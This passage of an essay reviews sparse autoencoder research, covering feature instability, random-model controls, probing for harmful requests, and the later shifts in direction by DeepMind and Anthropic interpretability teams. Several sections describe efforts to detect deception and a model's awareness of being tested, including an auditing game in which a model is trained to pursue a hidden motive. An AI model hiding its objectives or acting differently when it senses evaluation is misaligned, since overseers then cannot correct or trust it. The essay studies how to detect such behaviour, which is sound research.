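One reply is that a model has far more true features than any dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. Some evidence fits this view. Many unshared features are interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and the rarest features are the least likely to be shared. Overlap also falls as dictionaries grow, as expected if small dictionaries all find the same common features and large ones each find a different selection of rare ones. But we would also expect overlap to fall if there were many equally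 good ways to divide up the same activations. Paulo and Belrose favor this second view, and call a dictionary a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan traced part of the instability to a specific cause in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions, and expected the most important ones to be the most reproducible. But in GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

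The cause is a handful of enormous activations, which put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers along a single direction, v. For any direction u perpendicular to v, features along v + u and v − u add up to 2v, so together they can reconstruct v perfectly. A TopK autoencoder limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so training doesn't favor one u over another, and each run learns a different one. Removing one feature of the pair leaves the other's u component uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes an arbitrary feature look important.

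Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding features that partly align with v from the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining. An L1 penalty, which researchers had worked to get rid of because it shrinks activations, also helps keep the important features stable. The penalty for building 2v is 2 with one aligned feature and 2√2 with the pair. Autoencoders of the 2023 type shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features without any correction.

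This answers the objection for the features that matter most to the model's predictions, but not for the dictionary as a whole, where sharing remained between 44% and 68% after the correction. The test was also more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, because several features could match the same partner.

### Random models and random dictionaries

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 control on a larger scale. It trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each sampled feature, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new text matched the description. The random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' in many settings. Scores fell to near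 chance only in a further control, in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

The original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, made this result sound worse for SAEs than it is. A random network still gives the word "small" a consistent representation, which an autoencoder can pick out. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by any matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum of different directions with the same coefficients. The random models' features were mostly of this simple kind and, unlike the trained models' features, did not become more abstract in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features in their shuffled model. Heap and colleagues add that such features get high automated scores because they are easy to describe, and that the gap between trained and random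 models narrows as models get larger. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. The experiment doesn't bear on the 2023 evidence from effects on output, since a random model has no sensible output to affect.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the trained model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another did the same to the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If the standard tests detect real features, a normal autoencoder should easily beat all three.

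The soft-frozen version came close to the normal one on Gemma 2 2B. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature. On a test of causal editing, it scored 0.73 against 0.72. The goal of that test is to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

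But a soft-frozen dictionary is not really random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a feature that starts out perpendicular to a true feature can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. The strictly frozen versions did worse. In one comparison they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, against 85% for normal training. With the decoder frozen, causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, and with the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. A frozen decoder could match normal training only on concept detection. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will fit any given concept by chance.

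Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself, which seems right. The results do weaken any inference from "people can label these features" to "the model uses them", including the part of the 2023 case that rested on interpretability scores. The 2023 intervention tests are harder to dismiss. The causal-editing test learns which combination of features to change, and a good combination may exist even in a poor dictionary. Bricken and colleagues instead turned on a single feature, chosen for what activates it, and got the output one would predict from its label. Korznikov and colleagues did not try this with frozen dictionaries, which would be a useful experiment.

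### Is there a list to find?

All of this assumes that a model has true features for an autoencoder to find or miss. In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, argued that this assumption is only partly true. There is good evidence for the weak version, that models represent many concepts as directions. The strong version is that a model's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning people can understand.

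One problem is that "a single concept" is not well defined. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and a bigger dictionary won't settle which. Another is that a program can contain variables, such as a counter that tracks how many times a loop has run, that can't be understood without knowing the program, so looking at the texts that activate them would not reveal what they do. A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store in any particular place. If a chess program chooses a move because it searched 200 moves ahead, there may be no internal variable that holds the reason.

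The critic was objecting to the plan to make models safe by listing all their features, not to the use of SAEs to find particular things. Bricken and colleagues had not committed themselves to the strong version. I find the argument against the plan convincing, because a complete list of directions could still leave out how the model reaches its decisions.

Joshua Engels and colleagues raised a more concrete difficulty in 2024 when they found that some concepts take up more than one dimension. In GPT-2, for example, the days of the week lie around a circle. Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that the usual definition of a linear representation had combined the claim that each feature is a single direction with the claim that features add up when they occur together and grow longer as they get more intense. Olah considered the second claim the important one, and a circle can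 satisfy it. Each point on the circle is then a direction with a fixed meaning, and a point between Tuesday and Wednesday might mean midnight.

This keeps linearity but drops the idea of a fixed list of features. A circle contains infinitely many directions, and Olah noted that none of them is privileged. An autoencoder has to cover the circle with a finite number of features, and if the model uses the whole circle evenly, rotating those features by the same angle works just as well. Different runs could then produce different features, as Paulo and Belrose suggest, and larger dictionaries would keep dividing the circle into smaller pieces. Both results would look like failures to find the true features, even though the model's own unit is the circle.

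Even if every true feature is a single direction, an autoencoder may not recover it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) that SAEs generally fail to recover true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse. Their example has three true features in two dimensions, one along the first axis and two pointing in opposite directions along the second. If the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation vector is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The best autoencoder assigns the features strengths of (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. If only one feature is present at a time, nothing cancels and recovery is exact.

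The proof is less damaging than it sounds. In this example the autoencoder learns all three directions correctly and gets only their strengths wrong. Neither another method nor the model's own later layers could recover the true strengths from the activations alone, because strengths of (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce exactly the same vector. The proof also assumes a simplified autoencoder with no sparsity penalty or offsets.

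Korznikov and colleagues found a more worrying failure in an experiment with artificial data. They created 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of features. When all the true features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including Matryoshka, recovered almost none, though they explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained 71% of the variance, so the usual measure of reconstruction could not show which dictionary was closest to the true features.

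## Whether the features proved useful in practice

Korznikov and colleagues generated their own data, so they could count the true features their autoencoders missed. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so nobody can grade a dictionary against one. Critics therefore tested dictionaries indirectly, by checking whether a sparse autoencoder does better than a simpler method at a task that people want done for its own sake and can describe without mentioning interpretability.

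Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made the case for this test in 2025. They argued that an approximate list of features might be enough for the larger hopes for SAEs, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, but that a tool that will eventually do that should already make something new possible. The team was even willing to count it in an SAE's favor if it nearly matched the simpler method, as long as it worked differently. The team had good reason to hope SAEs would succeed, because it had put much of its effort into them, including Gemma Scope.

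### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful user requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The standard tool is a linear probe, which computes w·x + c from an activation vector x and labels the prompt harmful if the result is high enough. Researchers fit w and c to labeled examples. They can also fit a probe to an SAE's feature activations, limiting it to a few features.

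Smith and colleagues expected that limiting a probe to a few features would help it on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can pick up accidental clues in its training data, such as a bracket that often ends prompts of one kind. A more limited probe should rely on only the most important concepts, and those should carry over to new kinds of prompt. The roughly 4,000 training prompts included harmful requests that looked innocent and innocent ones that looked harmful. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other collections and used disguises that the probes had not seen.

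The linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

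One possible explanation for the gap was that the autoencoders had been trained on general text, without any conversations. The team retrained them on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. The team also trained an ordinary linear probe, which could use any direction, on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, and this loss may explain some of the remaining gap.

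Smith and colleagues could not tell whether these particular autoencoders were at fault or the whole approach was. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. Or it may be simple, but the autoencoder learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. An autoencoder might also represent the accidental clues as cleanly as the real ones, and then limiting a probe to a few features would not help it pick the right ones. This last possibility weakens the test itself, and the team was unsure, in hindsight, whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

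The team nevertheless paused its basic research on SAEs. The probing result alone would not have been enough, but other groups were reporting similar disappointments, and the team thought a real breakthrough should not have so much trouble beating simple methods. It suspected the field had over-invested in SAEs. It wrote that "this is not a statement that we think SAEs are useless", and expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling behavior. It thought further work on their flaws was worthwhile because nobody yet knew which ones could be fixed.

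### More contests with simple methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, also reported disappointing results. It tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, with tasks that included picking out front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It covers far more ground than the first study, but the two are not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

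The study compared SAE probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression (a linear probe) to small neural networks. It also made the tasks harder in four ways: giving the probes as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeling up to half the examples, and changing the kind of text between training and testing. Starting with ready-made concepts ought to help most under these conditions.

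With so many datasets and methods, an SAE probe is bound to score best on some dataset by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset as a practitioner would, before seeing the test results. They picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. When examples were scarce or one answer was rare, SAE probes were picked more often, on up to 40 datasets, but including them still did not improve the average.

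When labels were wrong or the text had changed, the validation set would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression instead of using this procedure. SAE probes showed no meaningful advantage with wrong labels and often did worse when the text changed.

Being able to read the features did help a little. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight features that best separated the examples was for scientific equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight by relevance, based on their descriptions. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the score on changed text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, while a third task seemed to need all eight. A person can't edit the weights of an ordinary linear probe this way, but the experiment covered only three tasks.

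Simple methods also did well at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by altering its activations. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment did not compare turning up a feature with other ways of getting the same behavior. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, made that comparison, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Smith and colleagues counted this among the results that changed their minds, along with a study with negative results on using SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models. They also mentioned a test by the safety organization Apollo Research in which linear probes were better at detecting deception. They cited one case where SAEs did better than rival methods, at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), but they considered the task somewhat contrived and the concept easy for an SAE to learn.

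Bricken and other Anthropic researchers got a more favorable result in 2024, when their SAE classifier detected biology-related misuse slightly better than a linear probe. The classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so it could pick up evidence scattered over many tokens. Smith and colleagues found that using the highest activation made little difference in their own experiment, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about harmfulness at the token that ends the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE classifier using this method can beat a probe that uses only one token, but does not systematically beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Much of the 2024 advantage may therefore have come from using the whole prompt, which a classifier can do without an SAE.

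### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. For detection, they also had the labeled examples that a linear probe needs. An SAE doesn't need labels, so its natural use is to find something nobody thought to look for.

In an early version of the DeepMind team's experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting punctuation. The team doubted that it would have noticed this from linear probes alone. It corrected the formatting before the final comparison, which presumably made the linear probe better on unfamiliar prompts. The published result may therefore understate the SAE's contribution.

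Kantamneni and colleagues found that so many labels were wrong in a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that a single SAE feature identified the grammatical ones about as accurately as the labels did. They could also find this kind of flaw without an SAE, for example by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages where it responded most strongly. So far, then, SAEs have been useful for checking datasets but not necessary.

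Auditing a model for a hidden objective is closer to what safety researchers want. Anthropic has studied this with a game in which one team trains a model to have a secret motive and an auditor tries to discover it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose secret motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Interpretability tools had enabled auditors to win in earlier experiments, and Smith and colleagues named auditing as one of the more promising uses of SAEs. But the tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behavior to the training data that caused it. Without that data, auditors using the existing tools, apparently including SAEs, won less than 3% of the time. Developers usually have the training data, so the earlier successes matter, but they depended on the data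 containing evidence of the motive.

Circuit tracing is a more demanding use of the features. Researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones and the output, and draw the result as a network called an attribution graph. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used circuits of SAE features to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed this and two other successes. They called them promising but noted that each study examined a single example in detail and that the comparisons varied in rigor.

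*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why good features are not enough to make a circuit readable. The direct connection from one feature to a later one depends on the product w·d, where d is the direction the first feature writes to the residual stream and w is the direction the second reads from. Because of superposition, these directions can't all be perpendicular, so w·d may be large for two unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many connections between features that never fired together over millions of tokens. An attribution graph for one prompt can leave these connections out because it includes only features active on that prompt, but these connections are a serious obstacle to the larger aim of reading a model's weights like a program.

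By late 2026, some researchers were also proposing neurons, which the 2023 paper had treated as a poor place to start, as an alternative to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers can study modern networks without untangling them first.

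Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety tasks in *Part 2*. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons need no extra training, so a sparse autoencoder is now worth training only if it also improves on them.

### Where the two leading teams went next

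Google DeepMind's team built a research program around its test of usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and other team members on 1 December 2025, describes a move over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems. The team would choose problems that suited its skills and measure progress by experiment. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* began with an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. The team treats SAEs as one tool among several and is not committed to finding a complete set of features.

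Anthropic kept the idea of an autoencoder but replaced the features with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written explanation, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also led the sparse probing study.

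In the auditing game, an auditor with this tool but without the training data found the hidden motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though that was at least four times the rate without the tool. On 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, the tool's explanations indicated that Claude knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined.

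Anthropic presented the new tool as an answer to a practical weakness of SAEs, whose output only trained researchers can interpret. The tool explains activations in prose, which is easier to read but can be false. One explanation mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text, and an invented claim about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. Training does not directly reward truthful explanations, just as SAE training does not reward meaningful features. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, while an SAE processes each token in a single step, so the tool is impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

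Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) continued. In June 2026, Anthropic called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behavior. Its researchers would typically find a worrying transcript, see which features were active in it, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. The main difficulty was that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

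One remedy was to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the averages. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model judged the new features the better description of a turn 77% of the time. Picking out which of ten turns a set of features came from worked 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often refer to specific words.

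On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a broader change of direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had aimed to fully understand neural networks "by decomposing them into interpretable components" and working out how the components interact. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

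Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. That judgment concerns the most ambitious goal of decomposition, and SAEs could fall short of it and still be useful, as Anthropic had said they were six months earlier. It does not apply to *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported a method and left open whether its features were the model's own units. Several of Lindsey's reasons would also apply if decomposition had gone well. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less, and Anthropic has had real incidents of unwanted behavior to investigate. For monitoring, the team finds translating activations into text more tractable than fully accounting for mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that do this, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to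 be the main defense.
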